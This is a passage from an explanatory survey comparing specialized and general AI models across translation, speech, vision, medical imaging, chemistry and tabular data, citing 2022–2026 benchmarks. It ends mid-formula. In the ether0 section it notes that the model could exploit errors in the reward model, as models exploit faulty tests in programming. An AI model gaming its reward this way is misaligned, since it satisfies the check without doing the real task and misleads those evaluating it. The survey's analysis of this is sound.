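The WMT26 organizers presented their results in Budapest on October 28 and 29, 2026. Each text in the contest now came with instructions, such as to use a formal voice, follow a glossary or preserve HTML, and ignoring them counted as an error. The organizers also changed the judging, planning to have people assess every system except obviously broken ones instead of using metrics to choose the finalists. They ran a separate task on compressing models, which is more relevant to cost.

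Kanojia and colleagues entered their collection of selected translations as a contestant, using a version that relied mainly on MetricX and penalized translations into the wrong language. They later recomputed the entry's results from the published human scores, which made it an unplanned test of language models tuned for translation. Developers usually make such models by continuing a general model's pretraining on multilingual text, fine-tuning it on good translations and then rewarding translations that a metric or another model rates highly. The collection drew on three of these models: Google's TranslateGemma, Tencent's HY-MT1.5 and Tower-Plus.

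| Model | MetricX error, all its translations (lower is better) | Human score, selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 27B | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 7B | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus 9B | 9.51 | 63.9 |

MetricX scored TranslateGemma above both frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But among the translations the selector kept, people scored TranslateGemma's about 25 points lower than those from the frontier models. Harder passages don't explain the difference, because Gemini's own contest entry averaged 82.5 where the selector had kept an open model's translation and 82.8 where it had kept a frontier model's.

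The comparison still puts the tuned models at a disadvantage. People scored only the translations that MetricX had picked, which may include the ones it overrated most. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 also ran with their own fixed prompts, so they probably never received the instructions that the annotators graded them on. The gap was widest on spoken material, where systems worked from faulty automatic transcripts while annotators watched the original video. A general model may be better at guessing what the speaker said from a garbled transcript.

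Another tuned model did much better. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a system built from Qwen3-14B-Base through further pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with added checks on the format of the output. It is almost certainly the entry listed as Lumen in the results. Kanojia and colleagues compare their collection with six of the strongest entries on the same passages. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the collection by about 6.8 points, TRIVE and Wayfinder each by 6.7, and Lumen by 6.6. The gaps between these four are too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 led by only 4.3.

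The sixth entry specializes in another way. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models write a series of translations, each meant to improve on the last, and then vote on them in pairs. The entry led the collection by about 4.8 points, so the extra work did not make it score above Gemini.

The human scores also changed the ranking of the metrics. *Hy-MT3* cites the organizers' figures for how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Language models used as judges reached about 0.92. The character-overlap measure chrF reached 0.89, ahead of the learned metrics COMET at 0.86 and xCOMET at 0.82. A version of COMET that works without a reference translation reached 0.72. Overlap measures may have moved up because so many developers now use learned metrics in training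 or selection.

GPT-5.5 had the best chrF score of any system when Kanojia and colleagues used their collection as the reference, but human judges ranked it eighth. GPT-5.5 had written 23% of that collection, so its score partly reflected how closely its translations resembled its own writing.

Automatic metrics can also underrate human translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranked the entries in the same contest and placed translations that people wrote from scratch 13th on average. Those translations came first in the human scores that Kanojia and colleagues analyzed. The size of their lead is uncertain, because they covered only a few of the language pairs and not every system was scored on the same passages. But neither the general models nor the tuned ones had clearly overtaken a careful human translator.

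## Web-scale training for speech and vision

Unlike translation, speech recognition and computer vision start with sound or images rather than text, and for decades engineers divided the work among separate components. In a typical speech system, one component found the parts of a recording that contained speech, a second identified who was speaking, a third turned the sound into words, and a fourth added punctuation and wrote "twenty-five" as "25". Computer vision similarly used one network to name the main object in a picture, another to draw boxes around objects, and a third to estimate distances, each trained on images that people had labeled for that task.

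The cost of labeling kept these systems narrow. A typical academic speech dataset had about 1,000 hours of transcribed audio, and one team that pooled seven datasets got only 5,140 hours. Training on web data avoids this cost, because the web is full of recordings with transcripts and pictures with captions. These labels are much less reliable, but there are far more of them.

### Whisper

OpenAI's speech model Whisper is the best-known result of this approach. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). About 117,000 of those hours were in languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired non-English speech with an English translation. Whisper uses a standard encoder-decoder architecture, and *Whisper-AT* (2023) identifies the training data as its main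 difference from earlier models.

One model does several of the old pipeline's jobs in turn:

1. Software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is at each pitch and moment.
2. The encoder reads the spectrogram.
3. The decoder writes a marker for the language, or one that means nobody is speaking.
4. Further markers set the task, either transcription or translation into English, and whether to include timestamps.
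5. The decoder writes the text, with punctuation and capitals.

The markers are ordinary tokens, so training can use the usual next-token loss for everything. Speaker labeling still needs a separate component because Whisper does not do it.

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) suggests that scale and diversity can be a powerful substitute for careful curation. But Radford and colleagues filtered Whisper's training data heavily. They removed transcripts that looked like the output of other speech recognizers, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. They checked that the audio and transcript were in the same language, and inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors. Many mistakes still got through. Most of the 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh-to-English translation were English recordings with English captions, and Whisper translated Welsh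 badly.

### Why Whisper generalized

The usual measure of a transcript is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a doctor says "The patient takes fifteen milligrams of warfarin on Monday mornings," and the transcript has "fifty" for "fifteen" and leaves out "on". That is two errors in ten words, or 20%, and the dangerous error counts no more than the harmless one.

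The standard speech recognition test in 2022 was LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The best specialized system had an error rate of 1.4% on its clean recordings, and Whisper's was about 2.5%. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model from Meta, that was trained on LibriSpeech and had the same error rate as Whisper on the clean recordings. On 13 other test sets, including phone calls, meetings and accented speech, wav2vec 2.0 had an average error rate of 29.3%, compared with 12.8% for Whisper. The smallest Whisper model, with 39 million weights, had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other test sets.

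This happens because a dataset's test recordings share the peculiarities of its training recordings. LibriSpeech contains people reading aloud from books, so a model can score well by learning how audiobooks sound. Whisper was not trained on LibriSpeech, and its training data was too varied for it to rely on the peculiarities of one kind of recording. Added noise had a similar effect. Many LibriSpeech-trained models beat Whisper on nearly clean audio, but all of them did worse than Whisper when the audio included enough chatter from a pub.

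More data helped unevenly. Going from 54,000 to 680,000 hours lowered the average English error rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%, but lowered the average for other languages from 36.4% to 29.2%. Across languages, the error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in training data, which corresponds to

WER ∝ D^(−1/4),

where D is the number of hours in that language. Cutting an error rate from 40% to 10% would therefore take 256 times as much data, which many languages do not have.

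Whisper also lost to specialists that had enough training data from the same source as the test. On one multilingual test with ten hours of labeled training data per language, Whisper had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for the best specialist. On another test with about ten times as much labeled data, Whisper had an error rate of 13.6%, compared with 8.1% for the best specialist. Some of the specialists were probably also pretrained on recordings from the same source as the second test, so the additional labeled data may not explain the whole difference.

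Whisper is a data-type foundation model, not a general model, because it takes only audio as input. Its success shows that broad training data can beat narrow data within speech, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot can replace a speech recognizer.

### Speech recognition in 2026

Many of the best recognizers now combine the two kinds of model, pairing an audio encoder with a decoder that was previously a language model. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, with results updated to March 27, 2026. The table shows results on short English recordings. The models were timed on the same kind of chip, usually while processing many recordings at once.

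| Model | Type | Word error rate | Time per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | Dedicated | 5.42% | 7 seconds |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B | Dedicated, with language-model decoder | 5.52% | 13 seconds |
| Microsoft Phi 4 Multimodal | General, also takes text and images | 6.02% | 24 seconds |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Dedicated | 6.05% | 1 second |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | General language model with audio input | 6.62% | 67 seconds |
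| Whisper Large v3 | Dedicated | 7.44% | 25 seconds |

The models differ little in accuracy but greatly in speed. Parakeet makes about as many errors as Phi 4 and is 22 times as fast. Voxtral does better on five other European languages, where its error rate of 3.70% is the lowest of any open model, just below Cohere's 3.83%. The commercial recognizer ElevenLabs Scribe v2 has a much lower rate of 2.67%.

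Frontier models come closer to the best recognizers. In February 2026 tests by Artificial Analysis, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an overall error rate of 2.3%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 2.9% and Whisper Large v3 4.2%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Scribe v2 did best on voice commands and similar speech and on company earnings calls, while Gemini 3 Pro narrowly beat it on parliamentary speeches, with an error rate of 1.7% against 1.8%. The Decoder adds that Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription. If so, a general model came within 0.6 percentage points of the best dedicated one as a side effect of its broader training.

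Scribe's lead was clearest on the voice-agent recordings, at 1.6% against 2.5% for the best Gemini model. Artificial Analysis keeps that dataset private, so contamination is unlikely to have helped either model.

Google has since released a version of Gemini dedicated to transcription anyway. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* reports error rates of 2.6% for complete recordings and 4.0% for live speech, both measured by Artificial Analysis. Live transcription is harder because the model has to commit to words before it hears the rest of the sentence. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested live transcription in June, the models that best combined accuracy and low delay included ones from Cartesia, ElevenLabs and Deepgram, which all specialize in speech.

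Word error rate may understate what general models add. Google says its model can remove filler words and resolve corrections like "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday". A user dictating an email would want that, but the missing words would count as errors against a word-for-word transcript.

### CLIP and Segment Anything

In vision, OpenAI's CLIP (2021) made similar use of web captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. During training, it receives a batch of images with their captions and learns to match them. For image i, the probability it gives to caption j is

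p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ),

where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ controls how sharply the model prefers the best match. Training raises the probability of the true caption. To sort pictures into new categories, a user writes a caption for each one, such as "a photo of a heron", and CLIP picks the closest. Earlier classifiers could only choose from the list of labels they had trained on.

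CLIP also showed that testing a model on the same dataset it was tuned on can be misleading. Radford and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2% but did not improve average accuracy on seven other sets of photographs of the same objects. Many general models now process images with an encoder trained in a similar way to CLIP.

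Captions rarely give an object's exact location, so they are a poor source of outlines. Meta instead trained its Segment Anything Model, or SAM (2023), on a huge collection of outlines. Annotators corrected the model's suggestions, Meta retrained it on the corrected outlines, and eventually SAM produced most of its own training data. Given a point or a box, it outlines the object there, even if its training data didn't include that kind of object. SAM 2 added video, and SAM 3 can find every object that matches a short phrase. SAM works on almost any image, but it is still a specialized system because it only outlines objects.

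### General models on standard vision tasks

To compare general models with such specialists, researchers must get an outline or a depth map from a model that writes text. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) broke each task into many simple questions. To locate a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a three-by-three grid and asked the model whether each cell contained any part of the sheep. They then discarded the empty cells and repeated the process on what remained. For outlines, software split the picture into small patches of similar color, and the model labeled each patch. For depth, the model judged which of two patches was farther away, and an algorithm combined many of these judgments into a ranking.

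These methods are coarse, so a poor result might be the fault of the grid. The researchers therefore forced the specialists' answers through the same grid or patches. The table compares GPT-4o, the best of the general models without reasoning, with a leading specialist for each task. Several rows depend on *intersection over union*,

IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by either shape.

If a predicted box is the right size but a fifth of its width too far to the right, its IoU is 0.67. It counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.75.

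| Task and measure | Specialist | Specialist, same constraints | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object, accuracy | 90.9 | – | 77.2 |
| Locating objects, precision at IoU 0.5 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 60.6 |
| Locating objects, precision at IoU 0.75 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 32.0 |
| Labeling every pixel, mean IoU | 65.5 | 60.6 | 44.9 |
| Outlining the object at a point, mean IoU | 80.9 | 72.4 | 59.1 |
| Ranking pixels by depth, correlation | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
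| Left-right slope of surfaces, correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.14 |

The specialists outperformed the general models on every task. On precise location, the coarse grid accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's deficit, but GPT-4o still trails by 21 points under equal constraints. The general models were weakest on three-dimensional shape. GPT-4o's negative score in the last row means it tended to confuse left-facing surfaces with right-facing ones.

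The questions raised GPT-4o's precision at the looser threshold to 60.6, from 17.7 when Ramachandran and colleagues simply asked it for the coordinates of objects. But the method is far too expensive for ordinary use. Labeling the pixels of 500 images with GPT-4o cost $232, or about 46 cents an image. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same job for $14 with only slightly lower accuracy.

Reasoning models did better on geometry. On a small set of images, OpenAI's o3 reached a correlation of 0.48 on left-right slope, while GPT-4o scored −0.30. The researchers had chosen images on which GPT-4o did especially badly, which exaggerates the difference. But some of the improvement is real, because the smaller o4-mini also beat GPT-4o on left-right slope across all the images, with a correlation of 0.22 compared with −0.14.

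A model that generates images could skip the questions and draw the answer. Ramachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o's image generator a picture with a red dot on an object and told it to fill the whole object with red. Its mean IoU was 28.1, less than half of what GPT-4o had achieved through questions. The generator redraws the entire picture, so objects shift slightly and new ones sometimes appear. Its depth estimates were about as good as those obtained through questions, with a correlation of 0.52, but they were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In a smaller trial, asking for near points to be dark instead of light lowered the correlation from 0.45 to −0.12.

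All of these models date from April 2025 or earlier, and their developers have replaced them. The specialists have improved as well, so these scores don't measure today's gap. Ramachandran and colleagues expected general models to close the gap once developers trained them to produce outlines and depth maps directly. That would repeat what happened in programming, where the winning general models had trained heavily on the specialists' task.

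### Medical images

Medical scans are rarer on the web than photographs, so specialized models should have an advantage on them. The evidence for this depends on which general model the specialized model is compared with.

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compared RETFound, a model with 303 million weights pretrained on retinal images, with small networks pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same labeled scans.

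| Task | Best ImageNet network | Best RETFound model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-way diagnosis from cross-section scans | 97.96% | 97.29% |
| Diabetic macular edema | 99.24% | 99.06% |
| Glaucoma | 93.19% | 92.57% |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 69.61% | 71.15% |

Retinal pretraining raised accuracy on only one of the four tasks, grading how far diabetes had damaged the retina. On that task, RETFound led its closest rival by 1.5 points but was 11 times the size, and the smaller network was slightly ahead on F1, which here gives each grade equal weight. On glaucoma, RETFound led on F1 but not on accuracy. The scores are each model's best result on the validation images, not results from a separate test set, so gaps this small are uncertain. Pretraining of some kind made a much larger difference, raising average accuracy by 5 to 18 points over starting from random weights.

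Pretraining on photographs of pets and furniture therefore worked nearly as well as pretraining on retinal images, provided that the model was then fine-tuned on thousands of labeled scans. This matches what Jeong and colleagues found for medical text. The result is very different without fine-tuning.

*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh et al., 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google released in 2025. The team further trained the image encoder of Gemma 3, a general model, on millions of medical images with text. They kept medical data to 2% of the mixture at that stage to preserve the encoder's general abilities. They then retrained the language model to work with the new encoder, using a mixture that was about 12% medical. The table compares two sizes of MedGemma with Gemma 3 and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, all tested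 zero-shot. Chest X-ray scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Test | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 48.1 | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Chest X-rays, ChestX-ray14 | 50.1 | 45.3 | 31.4 | 39.2 |
| Tissue slides | 69.8 | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retina | 64.9 | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |
| Skin | 71.8 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |

Both MedGemma models beat Gemini on everything except skin conditions. Those are the only conditions here that people commonly photograph with a phone and post online, which may be why Gemini does well on them. Size did not make up for missing data, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse on the chest X-rays than the 4-billion-parameter version.

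The comparison gives MedGemma an unfair advantage on tissue, retina and skin images, because it had trained on other images from the same sources. The two chest X-ray sets are a fairer test, since MedGemma had seen neither source. Its smaller version led Gemini by about 11 points on each. Google ran the tests and has since released newer Gemini models, so the lead may have shrunk. MedGemma's cost advantage is harder to close, as Sellergren and colleagues report that the most expensive model they compared had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B.

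MedGemma was also a better starting point for fine-tuning than Gemma 3, especially with only a tenth of the labeled data. But the best image encoders specialized for tissue slides still outperform MedGemma's on several tests, and MedGemma cannot process a CT or MRI scan as a three-dimensional whole.

### Seeing, reasoning and measuring

General models have taken over mainly on tasks where the answer is text. Describing a photograph, reading a scanned invoice and answering a question about a chart used to require different systems, and a frontier model now does all three. Its advantage grows when the question requires reasoning as well as image recognition. The medical model MedGemma 27B was better at spotting findings on X-rays, but it did much worse on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions that require drawing conclusions from a whole case. It answered 33.0% of the questions with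 images correctly, compared with 58.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.5% for o3.

Models still struggle to locate structures precisely in images, even with relevant training. Sellergren and colleagues tested models on drawing boxes around anatomical structures in chest X-rays. Gemma 3 27B had an IoU of 0.08, and MedGemma 27B, which had trained on such boxes, reached 0.16, still far too low to be useful. The team had not optimized MedGemma for this task, and doing so would probably improve the result.

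A general model can call a specialist instead of taking measurements itself. It could pass a photograph to SAM for an outline, for example, and Sellergren and colleagues suggest that large models could work with MedGemma in a similar way. The user would deal only with the general model, even though a specialist did part of the work. Each call adds a delay, however, which matters much more for live captions or a moving robot than for a medical report.

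## Molecules as text in chemistry

Frontier models have encoders for images but usually none for molecules, so chemists give them a molecule as a line of text. This causes little trouble when a question tests chemical knowledge, but much more when the answer depends on the molecule's exact structure.

### How SMILES works

The usual text format is SMILES, short for Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System. Take ortho-cresol, which has a ring of six carbon atoms. One ring atom carries a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens), and the next one carries an OH group. One SMILES string for it is

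`Cc1ccccc1O`

The capital C is the methyl carbon, each lowercase c is a carbon in the ring, and O is the oxygen. The string leaves out the hydrogens because software can work them out from the bonds each atom normally forms. Neighboring atoms in this string share a bond. A line of text cannot form a ring, so the two 1s mark the bond that closes it, between the first and last ring atoms.

The methyl and OH groups are therefore next to each other on the molecule but at opposite ends of the string. In para-cresol, the OH group is across the ring from the methyl group, and the string is `Cc1ccc(O)cc1`, where the parentheses mark a branch. To tell the two molecules apart, a language model has to match the digits and count around the ring. Ortho-cresol also has other valid strings, such as `c1ccc(C)c(O)c1`, and a model may give a different answer for each.

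A graph neural network receives the atoms and bonds directly. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the procedure. Each atom starts with a vector of features, such as its element. In each layer, the atoms exchange messages with the atoms they are bonded to and update their vectors, typically by a rule of the form

hᵥ ← U(hᵥ, Σᵤ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ)),

where hᵥ is the vector of atom v, the sum covers every atom u bonded to it, eᵤᵥ describes the bond, and M and U are learned functions. The network then combines all the vectors to predict a property. Information about the oxygen reaches the methyl carbon after three layers in ortho-cresol and five in para-cresol, so the difference between the molecules is part of the input. The order in which someone lists the atoms makes no difference.

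A 3D model also receives the position of every atom. These positions show whether the hydrogen of the OH group points toward the methyl group or away from it, which neither the string nor the basic graph records. Such details can affect how a drug fits into a protein.

General models still make many mistakes with SMILES. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, asked ten of them to convert the common names of compounds into SMILES strings. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 57%, although the reasoning models correctly answered about 90% of simple questions about compounds' properties. Chemistry software does the conversion almost perfectly, so a general model that can call it could avoid many of these errors.

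### Answering chemistry questions

General models do best on questions like those in a chemistry exam. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemBench, a set of 2,788 questions, about nine in ten of them multiple-choice. Nineteen chemists answered 236 of the questions and could use web search and drawing software on some of them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored nearly twice as high as the best chemist. But most of the volunteers who described their background were doctoral students, and no single chemist specializes in every topic on the test.

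The models did much worse when they had to work out a molecule's structure. One task was to predict the number of signals in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on how many kinds of hydrogen a molecule has. Ortho-cresol has six kinds, while the more symmetrical para-cresol has four. o1-preview answered only 22% of these questions correctly. The chemists saw drawings while the models received only SMILES, so the format may account for some of the difficulty. Mirza and colleagues also found that scores did not depend on the molecules' complexity. They suggest that the models relied on similarity to their training data instead of reasoning about the structure.

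Reasoning models have since done better on these structural questions. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) wrote 816 short-answer questions about molecular structure for *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*. Three reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings, while models without reasoning scored between 3% and 7%. Intermediate steps probably help because they let a model trace a string atom by atom.

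ChemBench scores had largely failed to show this difference. The preprint of *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* cites scores of 61% for GPT-4o and 64% for the reasoning model o1, and notes that models can often answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. High ChemBench scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can work with molecules.

### Reactions and synthesis

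To predict a reaction, a model has to write the exact structure of the product. One *ChemInsight* question is what iodosobenzene and allyltrimethylsilane produce. The correct answer is `IC1=CC=CC=C1CC=C`, where the ring is written with capital letters and alternating double bonds. The iodine and the three-carbon chain are attached to neighboring ring atoms but, as in ortho-cresol, appear at opposite ends of the string. An answer with the chain anywhere else on the ring scores zero.

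On questions that required writing a structure, Gemini 3 Pro earned 20% of the points and GPT-5 earned 8%. Over the whole test, Gemini scored 27.8% and human experts scored 36.3%. Hu and colleagues report that performance on SMILES answers accounts for about 82% of the variation in total scores. That share is high partly because questions that involve writing a structure carry about two-thirds of the points. Newer general models may do better than these two.

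Reinforcement learning can improve a general model's handling of structures considerably. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, which the research organization FutureHouse built from Mistral-Small-24B, a general model with 24 billion weights. They used no domain pretraining. The training had four stages:

1. The model imitated 14,021 shortened examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Many had wrong answers, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks.
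2. Seven copies each practiced a different group of tasks, with verifiable rewards like those used in programming.
3. One model trained on correct answers collected from all seven.
4. That model practiced all the tasks together.

The full set had 640,730 problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or changing a molecule to make it more soluble. On every task that required an open answer, ether0 beat both the general models of the time, including o1, and two language models specialized in chemistry. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%.

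Narayanan and colleagues also compared ether0 with Molecular Transformer, a dedicated model for predicting reactions.

| Model | Reactions used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ether0 | 46,000 | 70% |
| Molecular Transformer, as published | About 480,000 | 64.1% |
| Molecular Transformer, retrained on ether0's data | About 60,000 | Below 30% |

The test reactions came from the same collection as ether0's training data, which gave ether0 an advantage over the published Molecular Transformer. The retrained version is a fairer comparison, and it did far worse. General pretraining therefore seems to have greatly reduced the number of reactions ether0 needed for training. The experiment doesn't show which design would perform better if both trained on several hundred thousand reactions from the same source.

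ether0's reward for planning a synthesis depended partly on a competing model, Molecular Transformer. ether0 had to propose ingredients for a target molecule, and it earned a reward only if a supplier sold all of them and Molecular Transformer predicted that they would produce the target. ether0 could therefore exploit Molecular Transformer's mistakes, just as a model can exploit faulty tests in programming. The same check also cannot show that ether0 plans syntheses better than Molecular Transformer predicts reactions.

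The training also removed ether0's ability to follow general instructions and hold a conversation. It is therefore a specialized model made from a general one, so its results do not show that an off-the-shelf general model can replace a reaction predictor.

### Predicting measured properties

A computer can check a molecular formula instantly, but toxicity and solubility have to be measured in a laboratory. Many property datasets therefore have only a few hundred or a few thousand molecules, and the best method depends partly on how many molecules the dataset has.

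In 2024, Jablonka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on small chemical datasets by turning each entry into a question and an answer. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* reports that the tuned model matched or beat specialized models on various tasks. On one task, predicting whether a mixture of metals would form a single solid solution, it needed fewer examples to reach similar accuracy. Its advantage was therefore largest when data were scarce, and it shrank as the specialized models were given more data.

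A follow-up, *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models*, tested three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned models usually beat traditional machine learning on simple classification, such as sorting materials into two groups. On harder problems, their success depended on dataset size and the type of question.

Guo and Ding (2026), in *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?*, ran a much broader test of specialized methods. It covered 165,541 labeled records and 26 properties relevant to drugs, such as toxicity and activity against malaria. The classical models mostly used *fingerprints*, lists of numbers that record the small fragments a molecule contains. The table shows how often each type of model performed best in 156 comparisons.

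| Type of model | Input | Share of best results |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, such as random forests | Fingerprints and other computed features | 47.4% |
| Small language models pretrained on SMILES | SMILES strings | 28.8% |
| Graph neural networks | Atoms and bonds | 21.8% |
| Rules written by GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 | Patterns in the structure | 1.9% |

The classical models did best when the test molecules resembled the training molecules. Graph networks and SMILES models were more competitive on some of the tests with unfamiliar structures, but the main results are for whichever stage of their training scored highest on the test molecules. When Guo and Ding used a fixed stopping point, these models won less often. Access to the full graph was not enough to beat a good list of fragments, probably because the datasets were too small for a flexible network to learn better features. *Graph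 Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* gives the same explanation for graph networks' losses on small datasets.

The last row is weak evidence about how general models perform when used in other ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude wrote fixed rules, which software then applied to the test molecules. Guo and Ding did not fine-tune either model or ask it for direct predictions, so their results do not contradict the earlier success with fine-tuning.

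Another option is to give a language model the graph as well as the text. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) connects a graph encoder to a language model and reports relative gains of more than 20% over the strongest baseline on some property tasks. The baselines were other language models, so it is unclear whether the combination would beat a random forest.

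Contamination makes direct predictions from general models hard to interpret. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested for memorization by checking the digits of models' answers. Suppose the published value is 3.82. A model that understands the chemistry might predict 3.8, but the next digit is usually smaller than the measurement error, so a guess would be right only about one time in ten. The paper flagged a model on a dataset if its answers matched such later digits significantly more often than the best possible guesser that knew only the dataset's overall distribution of values.

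Researchers tested 22 frontier models on 12 datasets and flagged 89 of the 264 model-dataset pairs for possible recall of published values. Most of the flagged pairs involved five datasets that cover solubility, toxicity, boiling points and similar properties. On one dataset, a model's median error was 0.020 kilocalories per mole, far below the assumed uncertainty of 0.6 for most of the measurements. With reasoning at its lowest setting, only 47 pairs were flagged, so reasoning may raise property scores partly by helping models recall published values.

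Busch and colleagues then disguised the molecules by changing the characters in their SMILES strings and hiding the names of the compounds and the property. This reduced recall but also made the predictions less accurate. Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from removing useful chemical information, so the experiment can't establish how much of the original accuracy was due to memory.

### A larger general base

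If a general model's broad training helps it learn from scientific data, a larger general model should learn more from the same data. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes this claim about its trillion-weight model, which had broad training with extra scientific material. On 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins, the model averaged 52.45, while Biology-Instruction, a specialized model trained on the same underlying biological data, averaged 39.24.

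The specialist still won four of the tasks, including one on identifying families of RNA, where it led by 63.1 to 34.5. Two protein tasks account for nearly half of Intern-S1-Pro's average lead. On one, predicting how brightly a protein glows, Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1 and the specialist only 2.6. A score that low may mean the specialist failed to learn the task at all, which would make the average lead a poor guide to the usual difference.

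The comparison is also confounded, because the team rewrote the biological data in more fluent language for Intern-S1-Pro. Model size, breadth of training and text quality all changed together, so any of them could have caused the improvement. Training the smaller model on the rewritten text would show how much the wording mattered.

Intern-S1-Pro also beat larger companies' general models on some chemistry tests. On SmolInstruct, a set of small-molecule tasks, it scored 74.8, compared with 58.3 for Gemini 3 Pro and 48.2 for GPT-5.2. The team ran this test with reasoning switched off. If the general models also ran without reasoning, that probably lowered their scores, given how much reasoning helped in Runcie and colleagues' tests.

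In a more recent test, by contrast, general models outscored specialized ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,116 questions about what experimental evidence supports, using images such as spectra and microscope pictures. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialized models, including Intern-S1-Pro, averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialized one scored 29.0%.

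All four specialized models belong to the Intern family, so the result is weak evidence about other ways to specialize. Han and colleagues also caution that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialization from the effects of size, training and settings. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among the general models tested.

The errors suggest why scientific training was not enough. The most common error, about a third of the typical model's total, was reading the images imprecisely, such as taking the wrong value from a spectrum. Training on more chemistry text would not fix that. Web search and the ability to run code on the images helped the top models only a little. Gemini 4 Argon, which had only search, rose to 56.1%.

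## Tables and time series

The classical models that did best in Guo and Ding's drug tests work on tables. Each molecule is a row, each feature is a column, and the model predicts one more column. Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their data in this form. For about twenty years, the best predictors for tables were gradient-boosted trees, which a user trains from scratch on each new table. Other models, which are not chatbots, have now overtaken them on most standard tests.

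### How gradient-boosted trees work

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by simple yes-or-no tests on their columns and makes the same prediction for every row in a group. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a letting agent wants to predict monthly rents from a table of four flats. Each error is the true rent minus the predicted rent.

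| Flat | Size | District | Rent | Error at the start | Error after tree 1 | Error after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m² | Center | $900 | −200 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 40 m² | Suburb | $700 | −400 | −100 | 0 |
| C | 70 m² | Center | $1,500 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 80 m² | Suburb | $1,300 | 200 | −100 | 0 |

The model starts with the average rent, $1,100. To build the first tree, the software tries every possible split and keeps the one that reduces the errors most, which here separates flats larger than 55 m² from the rest. The small flats are $300 below the prediction on average and the large ones $300 above it, so the tree subtracts or adds $300. The remaining errors depend only on the district, so the second tree adds $100 in the center and subtracts $100 in the suburb. For a new 75 m² flat in the center, the model predicts 1,100 + 300 + 100 = $1,500.

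The general rule is

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x),

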